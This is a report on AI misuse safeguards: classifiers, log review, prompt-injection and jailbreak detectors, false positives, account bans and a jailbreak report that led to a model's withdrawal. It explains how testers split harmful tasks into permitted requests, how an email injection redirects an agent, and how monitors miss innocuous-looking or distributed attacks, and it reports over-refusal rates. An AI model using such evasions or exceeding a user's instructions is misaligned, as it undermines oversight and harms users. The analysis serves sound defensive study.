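Anyone, including a criminal, can claim to have permission. Anthropic's September card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore look for evidence outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a verification program in which classifiers block less for qualifying security professionals. OpenAI offers selected organisations an arrangement called Daybreak Blue for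 defensive work. On test tasks that involved demonstrating a vulnerability with a working exploit, Astra completed 2.4% under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. A later section covers how well identity checks work.

### Reviewing the logs

Even a good classifier can miss a harmful project whose steps are all acceptable. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, its testers divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, each with help from a second, weaker model.

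Providers review activity after the conversation to find such patterns. This layer combines an account's history with signals from the earlier layers to estimate the risk the account poses. OpenAI sends accounts that pass certain thresholds to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It considers whether the user has tried repeatedly or moved step by step towards something harmful. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that, for some models, the company may temporarily limit access while it reviews the activity. Other responses include stricter blocking and, in serious cases, a ban.

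Operators complicate this review, because thousands of customers may reach the model through one business account. OpenAI lets operators attach an identifier to each customer's traffic, so that it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. Without the identifier, OpenAI would find it hard to tell whether repeated attempts came from one persistent attacker or many curious customers.

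Reviewing logs also requires keeping them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models at least as capable, and uses it to manage malicious activity. Log review usually comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer. It may also miss someone who spreads a project over several accounts or, as Trajectory Labs' testers did, uses a second model for the most incriminating steps.

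### Detecting injected instructions

Most of these safeguards screen for dangerous content, which an indirect prompt injection need not contain. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her inbox, and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. Forwarding invoices is ordinary office work that the agent should do if the user herself asks, so a harmful-content classifier would be unlikely to flag the instruction.

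A prompt-injection detector has to assess a text's authority to instruct the model more than its subject matter. It can check incoming documents for instructions aimed at the model, or check the agent's actions for departures from what the user requested. Checking documents can stop an attack before the agent acts, but it may flag an instruction manual or an article about prompt injection. Checking actions avoids some of those false alarms but may detect an attack only after it has begun.

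OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra estimates whether an agent's actions fall outside the user's intended instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission. It receives the agent's reasoning text, its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. If it finds a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI presents the monitor as protection against agents that go beyond their instructions for any reason, not specifically as an injection detector.

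An agent that forwarded the invoices could trigger this monitor even though nothing in the email was dangerous in itself. An injection that only slanted the summary in a company's favour would be harder to catch, because the agent would still appear to be doing what the user asked. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent without holding up its work. The monitor can't intervene at all on certain requests through OpenAI's programming interface, because they carry no lasting identifier that would let it connect them and pause the conversation.

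An alarm about dangerous content may lead OpenAI to review the user's account, but after an alarm from the misalignment monitor, some OpenAI products show the user what the agent did and let her decide whether it is safe to continue.

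## How often does detection fail, and whom does it wrongly flag?

Published tests of jailbreak detectors give very different results. In two studies from 2026, one detector flagged about 93% of successful attacks and another flagged 12%. The studies used different test data, which explains much of the gap, so neither figure is a general detection rate.

### A probe that caught most recorded attacks

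The higher figure comes from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a November paper by researchers at Reflection AI, which makes the model Beam. They trained a probe on about a million labelled passages from recorded agent sessions, set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set, and kept that threshold for the later tests.

The probe wrongly flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless sessions (0.56%) in which people had used coding agents for ordinary work.

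To measure misses, the researchers replayed attacks that had already worked. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, had made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviours, and 1,282 had succeeded. In the replay, the probe flagged 1,195 of these successful attacks by the end of the answer. This reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.27% to 0.56%. The false alarm figure is also 0.56%, but only by coincidence.

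The result looks weaker when counted by behaviour. Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 behaviours, and on 16 of those the probe missed at least one successful attack. An attacker who wants one particular behaviour needs only one attack that works, so for those 16 the probe would have slowed the attacker without stopping them.

### A monitor that missed most of them

The lower figure comes from an audit published in August. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences that screen or alter what goes into a model. They ran six open models on their own workstation, without the other safeguards a provider would have. One defence, a sequential monitor, checks the conversation after every user message and halts it once enough evidence has built up. They tested it with attacks that spread a harmful goal over four messages.

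In their version of the monitor, each message gets a score ℓ, which is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack than like harmless conversation, and negative otherwise. The monitor keeps a running total G:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

The detector halts the conversation when G, the running total of the message scores, reaches a threshold. Since the total can't fall below zero, a long harmless opening can't offset a later attack. But if every message looks innocent by itself, the scores stay near or below zero and the total never builds up.

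Of the 6,000 conversations in the audit, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor flagged only 306 of those, or 12.1%. It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474, or 15.1%. Pratap and colleagues call these 523 false positives, though they appear to have been failed attacks. The 15.1% therefore doesn't show how often the monitor would flag innocent users, which the audit didn't measure. A provider would also want to catch failed attempts, and if all 6,000 conversations were attempts, the monitor caught 829, or about 14%.

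How often the monitor flagged a model's conversations also bore little relation to how often attacks on that model succeeded. Against DeepSeek-r1, 75.7% of the attacks succeeded, but the monitor flagged only 12.7% of its conversations. Against Gemma 4, 21% succeeded, and the monitor flagged 26.8% of its conversations.

### Why the results are so far apart

Reflection AI built its probe for one model and one kind of misuse, and trained it on many examples. The sequential monitor, by contrast, was a general add-on that anyone could attach to a model.

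The type of attack probably mattered at least as much. Pratap and colleagues note that the monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, where the individual steps looked more suspicious. The comparison is inexact because the developers hadn't specified how to add up the evidence, so the auditors chose the running total themselves. The same audit included a filter designed to catch machine-generated gibberish by flagging statistically odd text. It raised no alarms in 3,000 trials, including 346 successful jailbreaks, because the attacks were in fluent English.

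Researchers also choose different thresholds. *CT0* (2026) describes a detector that caught 88.9% of disguised harmful requests while flagging 6.7% of harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it caught 95.5% of the harmful requests but flagged 16.2% of the harmless ones. Reflection AI's probe shows the same trade-off. A stricter setting reduced false alarms on the coding sessions from 0.56% to 0.09%, but it also reduced the share of harmful sessions caught in the main test set from 94% to 80%.

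Grading errors also affect the results. Most of these tests use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a judge that mistakes failed attacks for successful ones inflates the measured success rate. Some of the 2,220 jailbreaks counted as missed by the sequential monitor may therefore have been harmless answers, although three people checked a sample of the judge's labels. Reflection AI found errors in the other direction. Its researchers read passages that the probe had flagged but the labels called harmless, in sessions that contained harm elsewhere. Many of these passages seemed to be harmful.

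Neither study let attackers adapt to the detector. Shade had adjusted its attacks to Beam's responses but received no feedback from the probe, and the auditors took most of their prompts from public sources. The audit is still good evidence that this monitor is weak against this type of attack, because a determined attacker should do at least as well as prompts that nobody designed to evade it. The probe's 93% is more likely to be too high, because an attacker who was repeatedly detected would look for something the probe misses.

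### What persistent attackers find

A more demanding test gives attackers time, feedback and a reward. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a demonstration protected by its classifiers. Four people got answers to all eight, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has since replaced that system several times.

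Cunningham and colleagues later paid testers to attack four systems, again with eight questions about dangerous weapons. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
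| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The production system did best. In about 1,700 hours, nobody found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the evidence for its advantage is thin. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the first system's rate and about two at the rate of the two middle systems, so the lower count could partly be luck. Paid testers may also not be the strongest attackers. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the system with two exchange classifiers, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

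The rates in this table are tiny because the testers made hundreds of thousands of attempts, most of which failed. The rates are closer to a measure of how much work it takes to find a technique, which the attacker can then reuse. A provider therefore can't treat them as the chance that an attack succeeds.

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, often describe tests of one safeguard at a time. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the public service, so those classifiers might still have blocked some of the attacks that got past the model's training. But attackers can try more than once. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten would succeed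 at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each refusal and some requests may never work. OpenAI therefore also runs tests in which an automated attacker adapts over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt.

In its September system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the top level of Anthropic's own proposed five-level scale, so the statement does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

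Outside testers also find that safeguards have improved a great deal but can still be broken. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found vulnerabilities in every system it examined. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, the second of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Xander Davies (2025) gave jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Providers concentrate their strongest classifiers on a few catastrophic risks, so a low failure rate for weapons questions shows little about the rate for fraud or harassment. Government testers have found universal jailbreaks against leading deployed safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that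 these include GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards.

How easily safeguards can be bypassed also depends on the provider. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for much less. These costs deter casual users more than well-funded criminals, who can also choose the model that is cheapest to jailbreak.

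### Who gets flagged by mistake

The 18 false alarms in 3,217 sessions (0.56%) came from ordinary programming. When Reflection AI tested the same probe at the same threshold on 750 harmless cybersecurity requests, it flagged 5.73% of them, about ten times the rate. A provider that advertised the lower rate would be accurate for most programmers but would greatly understate how often the probe wrongly flags security staff.

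Other detectors show the same pattern. With the defence in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a model refused 0.74% of harmless prompts from standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding, but 15.56% of those in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The model refused 12.22% of the XSTest prompts without the defence, so the defence added 3.34 percentage points. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), one filter blocked harmful requests 87 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless ones, but only 22 points more often than harmless ones chosen to be difficult.

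Some false positives come from vocabulary. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that terms such as "bomb", "commit suicide" and "Nazi party" could trigger filters in historical or medical discussions. The filters were large language models, which should be able to use context, but they still reacted to certain words. The study did not examine novelists separately, but someone writing a thriller about a poisoning would use much of the same language for months, often in dialogue that sounds like a real plan.

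Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. A small private test in the launch week, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 harmless academic questions. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, but none in mathematics or philosophy. The overall rate of 36% depends on how many questions came from each subject, so it doesn't describe typical use. The results by subject are more useful because they suggest that biology students would have been blocked far more often than philosophy students.

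After its August update, Anthropic still sent requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. To show why dangerous and legitimate research are hard to tell apart, it cited captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic reported that by September, Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

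A model that resists attacks better may refuse harmless requests either more often or less often. OpenAI found that Astra was generally less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse them. In biology, however, its score for answering harmless prompts fell from 0.989 to 0.978, roughly doubling the shortfall from a perfect score, while its score for handling the most dangerous prompts safely rose from 0.943 to 0.998.

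### How many flags are right?

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if real attempts are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider handles a million sessions, 0.1% of them are attempts, and its detector catches 90% of attempts. At the 0.56% false positive rate that Reflection AI measured on coding sessions, the detector would correctly flag 900 sessions and wrongly flag about 5,600.

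True flags = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

False flags = 999,000 × 0.0056 ≈ 5,594

Share of flags that are right = 900 ÷ (900 + 5,594) ≈ 14%

About six out of seven flagged sessions would be harmless. That proportion depends heavily on the assumed share of sessions that are attempts. If the share were 1%, about 62% of flags would be correct, and if it were only 0.01%, fewer than 2% would be. Providers rarely publish this share and may not know it, because they can't count the attempts they miss.

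A lower false positive rate greatly reduces the number of false flags. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or 500 in every million queries. That figure includes correct refusals, so at most 500 of those million queries were falsely flagged. Most of the refusals could still have been mistaken, since few people ask a chatbot for help with chemical or nuclear weapons.

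Requiring a second flag from another detector would remove most false flags if the second detector had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would flag 90% of the 900 real attempts, or 810, but only 0.56% of the 5,594 false flags, or about 31. Then 96% of the sessions with two flags would be real attempts, but the second detector would miss 90 real attempts that the first had caught.

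Two detectors' false alarms are independent if the second detector is no more likely to flag a harmless session that the first one flagged than any other harmless session. This is rarely true. The harmless sessions that the first detector flags are the ones that look most like attacks, such as a security tester's exploit code, a toxicologist's questions or a novelist's murder scene. The features that made them look suspicious are still there when the second detector examines them.

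The table shows how quickly the benefit disappears. It uses the same illustrative figures and assumes the second detector still confirms 90% of the real attempts.

| Chance that a wrongly flagged session is wrongly flagged again | Sessions wrongly flagged twice | Share of double flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56% (independent mistakes) | 31 | 96% |
| 10% | 559 | 59% |
| 50% | 2,797 | 22% |
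| 90% | 5,035 | 14% |

In the last row, the second detector confirms false flags as often as true ones, so it adds no information. No published figure shows which row fits a real pair of detectors. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than two text classifiers did, so combining different kinds of detector should help. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, and the table depends on how detectors treat harmless sessions.

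Flags that accumulate on an account over time are weaker evidence still. Even if errors were independent, a programmer with 500 harmless sessions a year, each with a 0.56% chance of a false flag, would get about three flags on average and have a 77% chance of at least two. A rule that removes users after two flags would therefore remove many heavy users who had done nothing wrong. Security professionals' requests trigger the probe ten times as often, so a long record of flags may only reflect their work.

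### What a flag can justify

A flag is usually enough to justify blocking an answer. If the flag is wrong, the user loses one reply or gets one from a weaker model, and can rephrase the request. A provider may reasonably accept several wrongful blocks to prevent one serious attack, especially where the harm could be catastrophic. Wrongful blocks are harder to justify for people whose whole field is covered by the classifier, because they face these small disruptions every day.

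A flag can also justify a closer look. In the example, a reviewer would have to examine about seven flagged sessions to find one real attempt, compared with about a thousand if they searched all million sessions. Having people do this at scale would still be expensive. A more careful automated review could handle most of the flagged sessions first, provided it uses information that the original detector lacked.

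A flag alone can't support a finding that the user deliberately broke the rules. In the example, the flag would be wrong 86% of the time. Even an accurate flag may not show an attempt to bypass safeguards, because most of these detectors judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. Someone who plainly asks for something forbidden and gives up when refused may still be flagged. A user who asked for nothing harmful may also be flagged because their agent read a stranger's hidden instructions.

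The provider needs evidence of what the user did before and after the flagged message to show that a bypass was deliberate. If a user is refused and then disguises the same request in five different ways, that is better evidence than five flags on unrelated days. Even that may not distinguish a hired tester from a criminal, since both would keep trying.

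## What happens to accounts that break the rules, and does it deter?

When a user repeatedly disguises a refused request, the provider can warn the user, restrict some features, close the account or report the user to the authorities. The order of these steps depends mostly on how much harm the provider fears. Providers sometimes impose penalties without human review first.

### From a flag to a ban

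Google says it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs of misuse, and once it confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product or by email. If violations continue, it may restrict the person's use of its generative AI products, their whole Google account, or both. The restriction notice includes a link to appeal. A novelist whose rewording has broken a rule would normally get a warning before losing any access. The penalty can still be severe, since many people keep their email, photos and documents in the same account.

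OpenAI immediately bans accounts that upload or request child sexual abuse material, without a warning first. It reports every such upload or request to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for these reports.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a longer process for serious misuse. Investigators study the activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts. They then use what they learned to improve Anthropic's classifiers and policies, and sometimes share it with governments. These improvements may matter more than the ban, because a better classifier can also stop the same person on a new account.

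Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Very few accounts can get that much attention, because Anthropic banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 alone, or about 63,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). Automated systems almost certainly made most of those decisions, so an appeal may be the first time a person looks at a case.

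### What the counts can show

Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026) give the same figures for the two halves of 2025, which makes it possible to follow the trend.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
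| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, which could reflect more users, more abuse or better detection. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by violation, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 11.4 million banned accounts had tried a jailbreak. The total includes accounts that broke its policy on the regions where it offers its services.

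The success rate of appeals more than tripled. Anthropic may have started banning more innocent users, or it may have become more willing to overturn bans. The 42,000 overturned bans are about 0.4% of all bans, but the share of mistaken bans is probably higher, because most banned users didn't appeal. If 10.6% of all bans were wrong, that would be about 1.2 million mistakes, but this estimate is probably too high, because users with a good case have more reason to appeal.

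OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no count of banned accounts. It lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or image, so these are not counts of offenders. Anthropic filed 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and 84% of them came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with known abuse images. Most of Anthropic's reports are therefore about uploads and are little evidence of how often anyone got a model to produce something forbidden.

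xAI published its figures in a court complaint against a user, Terry Harwood, whom it wants to pay for lawsuits over sexualised images made with Grok. As quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, leading to at least 244 arrests. These are a litigant's own figures, and xAI had an interest in showing that it enforces its rules.

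The figures work out to about one arrest for every 300 reports. This ratio isn't a success rate, because one person may be the subject of many reports and police may take months to act. The usefulness of each report also matters. In a separate lawsuit against xAI, a woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photo of her as a child. She says xAI reported only the original photo and didn't respond when investigators asked for the generated images.

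All these counts leave out the offenders the provider missed. If a provider bans 10,000 accounts for jailbreaking, it may have caught 90% of about 11,000 offending accounts or 10% of 100,000. The banned accounts may also belong to 10,000 different people, or to 1,000 people who each came back nine times. A rising count could therefore mean that enforcement is improving or that it is failing.

Enforcement also costs providers money when they remove paying customers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic told investors that customers who violated its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

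### An alleged failure of review

A lawsuit against OpenAI concerns an account that the company closed and then reopened. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her. Her allegations appear in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint her lawyers filed in San Francisco on April 9.

Doe alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and that OpenAI deactivated it on August 28, 2025. He appealed, and later that day OpenAI told him that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the ban and would consider no further appeals. The next day it apologised, told him the deactivation had been a mistake and restored his access. Doe says that a human member of the safety team made that decision.

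On November 13, Doe told OpenAI that the man was stalking her and sending her family and colleagues false psychological reports he had written with ChatGPT. OpenAI's support staff called this "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial. On April 8 a judge ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time.

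Doe has not seen the man's chat logs and relies largely on emails and documents that he sent her. Her lawyers write in the complaint that the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" when the reviewer restored it. Her evidence is a screenshot that the man sent her around September 25, almost a month after the restoration, so it doesn't establish what the reviewer could have seen.

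OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Doe's description of her November report. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs and to keep the account locked until May 6, when the court was due to consider a longer injunction. As of that order, no court had decided whether her allegations were true.

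If they are true, the detector worked, and the failure came at the step meant to protect innocent users. Published statistics would not show this failure, because a provider that counts overturned bans would record this one as a corrected mistake, whether or not the original ban was right. Many flags are false, so reviewers need to be able to reverse automated bans quickly, but a reviewer who sees only part of the record can also let a dangerous person back in.

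### Ways around a ban

A ban applies to an account, and the same person can often open another. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), Doe asked the court to block a user's existing account and to make OpenAI ensure that he had not created new ones. The second request is harder to carry out because a new account may have a different name, email address and payment card.

Someone with a stolen credential doesn't need to open an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The attackers stole a victim's API keys, codes that give a company's software access to an AI model, with the use billed to the company. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Such activity appears under the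 key's owner in the provider's records. Cancelling the key interrupts the owner's business, while the thief loses only the use of that key.

A banned user can also switch to a more permissive service or download a model and run it at home. They then lose any advantage in quality the first model had, and they pay for any hardware they need. The woman whose stepfather allegedly made abuse images claims he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. If so, the other providers' safeguards kept him off their services but didn't prevent the abuse.

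### Use spread over many accounts

An attacker can also spread the work across many accounts so that none looks unusual. The largest known examples involve distillation, or model extraction, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic claims that operators affiliated with Alibaba ran one such campaign through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Distillation is a different violation from jailbreaking, but in both cases the provider has to work out which accounts are linked.

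Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, asked whether a provider can do this from the queries alone, when payment and network records don't link the accounts. The monitor summarises the topics of each account's queries as a list of numbers. It then looks for groups of accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same way. Ordinary users also form such groups, for example when hundreds of students ask about the same homework. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only if

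S > B

where S is the score of the most suspicious group that week, and B is a threshold that groups of ordinary users should exceed in only 1% of weeks.

Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then froze the design and tested it on 17 later weeks. Three versions of the monitor caught undisguised campaigns in 86% to 100% of those weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign. In the development data, monitors that checked one account at a time had caught almost no campaigns. When the campaigns were disguised, the most robust version caught 50% to 96%, and the other two caught none. All three versions almost always missed the best-hidden campaign.

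However, hiding made the campaigns less effective. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected and tested it on school mathematics. The campaigns that evaded every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an undisguised campaign did. This result comes from one small model and one test, so the loss may be different for other attackers.

The detection rates probably overstate how well the monitor would work on a large service. In the tests, the 50 campaign accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the monitored accounts. Among 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no version of the monitor with both a reliable false alarm rate and good detection.

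Better software can't remove every limit. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some group of ordinary users behaves exactly like the campaign. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability d will also flag that group with probability d, so it produces false alarms in at least π × d of weeks. If the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, then

d ≤ α ÷ π

With π at 10% and α at 1%, the monitor can catch the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. Small groups of accounts innocently running a standard mathematics test on a model triggered one version of the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as real distillation did.

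Khilar advises providers to measure how similarly their ordinary users behave before relying on such a monitor. Khilar also advises them to set thresholds from whole past weeks of traffic, protect that data from contamination, and expect about twice the intended rate of false alarms. Providers should accumulate evidence over several weeks, and people should review the alarms before any enforcement. In the development data, 94% to 100% of the accounts that one version flagged belonged to the campaign, but that version caught only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

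The monitor works better when the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts. If payment or network records had exposed 30% of them, the monitor could identify 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts, though only in a favourable test where the campaign's size was known. A jailbreaker would probably be harder to find this way than a distiller. Khilar's simulated campaigns sent about 1,640 queries a week, while someone who wants a single forbidden answer may need only a few queries from each account.

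### Identity checks and trusted access

Providers can make bans harder to escape by tying accounts to people. A banned person who must show the same identity document again can't return with just a new email address. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* preserves two versions of a help page where Anthropic announces identity checks for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities. Anthropic's reasons include preventing abuse and enforcing its usage policies.

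In trusted-access programmes, such as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's verification program for security professionals, the model helps approved users with more of their security work. This access is valuable to a hired tester and hard to replace, so the threat of losing it makes the conduct rule a much stronger deterrent. The provider also gains evidence that no classifier could find in the text of a request.

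A passport shows who a tester is, but not that a particular company hired them to attack its server. A trusted account is also more attractive to thieves than an ordinary one, because the classifiers block fewer of its requests.

Identity checks reduce users' privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and a verified account can connect those questions to a legal name. A leak would then do more damage, and some people may stop asking. Limiting checks to high-risk capabilities, as Anthropic seems to be doing, lessens this problem because most users never need to verify.

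Trusted access excludes people who do legitimate security work but can't easily prove it. An established firm can produce contracts and references, but a student, a self-taught researcher or a freelancer in a country the provider doesn't serve may not be able to. They remain subject to the ordinary classifiers, which flag harmless security work far more often than other programming. The more a provider relies on trusted access to fix its false positives, the less reason it has to improve the classifiers for everyone else.

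### Do penalties change behaviour?

A simple model helps to explain whom a ban might deter. Let p be the chance that the provider catches someone, L what the penalty would cost them, and G what they hope to gain. A person who weighs these up will hold back if

p × L > G

Suppose a programmer would lose $5,000 worth of work if a provider closed their account. Even a 10% chance of a ban has an expected cost of $500, which is a lot to pay for a forbidden answer they're only curious about. A criminal who can replace an account for $20 faces an expected cost of only $18 at a 90% chance of detection, and raising that chance to 100% would add just $2. To deter the criminal, a provider would do better to make accounts harder to replace.

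People don't carefully calculate whether breaking the rules is worth the risk, and many have no idea how likely a provider is to catch them. A warning could deter casual users by showing them that the provider is watching, but it could also teach a determined attacker which attempts the provider notices.

The figures that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give for 2026 don't show whether warnings or bans reduce later attempts, because they don't include how many warned users stopped or how many banned users returned. Anthropic says that sophisticated and persistent attackers continuously test its safeguards, so penalties evidently don't deter everyone.

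Anthropic's case studies are weak evidence that strong safeguards may divert attackers. In the hacking operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which have stricter protections against it. But Fable became publicly available only in June, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. Even if the safeguards did put attackers off, they may have carried on with the company's other models.

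Reversing a ban might even encourage a user. Doe alleges that after OpenAI restored her former boyfriend's account, he demanded compensation and called the original flag a false accusation. She believes OpenAI's apology reinforced his belief that he was right and everyone else was wrong.

A provider could measure deterrence by randomly choosing which first-time, low-risk violators receive a warning and which only have their request blocked, then comparing how often each group tries again. It would have to recognise people who switched accounts, because otherwise they would appear to have stopped.

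Khilar proposes a related test for groups of accounts. The provider slows down a suspicious group during randomly chosen periods and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test detected every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of legitimate teams that kept backup accounts for such interruptions. With twelve one-week periods, the test would take about three months.

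## What happens when someone reports a jailbreak?

Penalties for jailbreaking can also apply to people who break a safeguard to report the weakness. Providers need these reports because they give them time to respond before a criminal finds the same bypass. In June 2026, a report about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model. Anthropic then switched it off for all customers, including those who had never tried to bypass its safeguards.

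### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Outsiders had already tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in a public bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks that worked only on specific, simpler tasks, and no universal jailbreak.

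Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing the new model. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards, and the company promptly notified Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

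The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the finding. The agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On Friday, June 12, officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He defended the guardrails and argued that a specific bypass was less dangerous than a broad jailbreak, according to POLITICO's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). The officials wanted him to withdraw the model voluntarily, and the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes.

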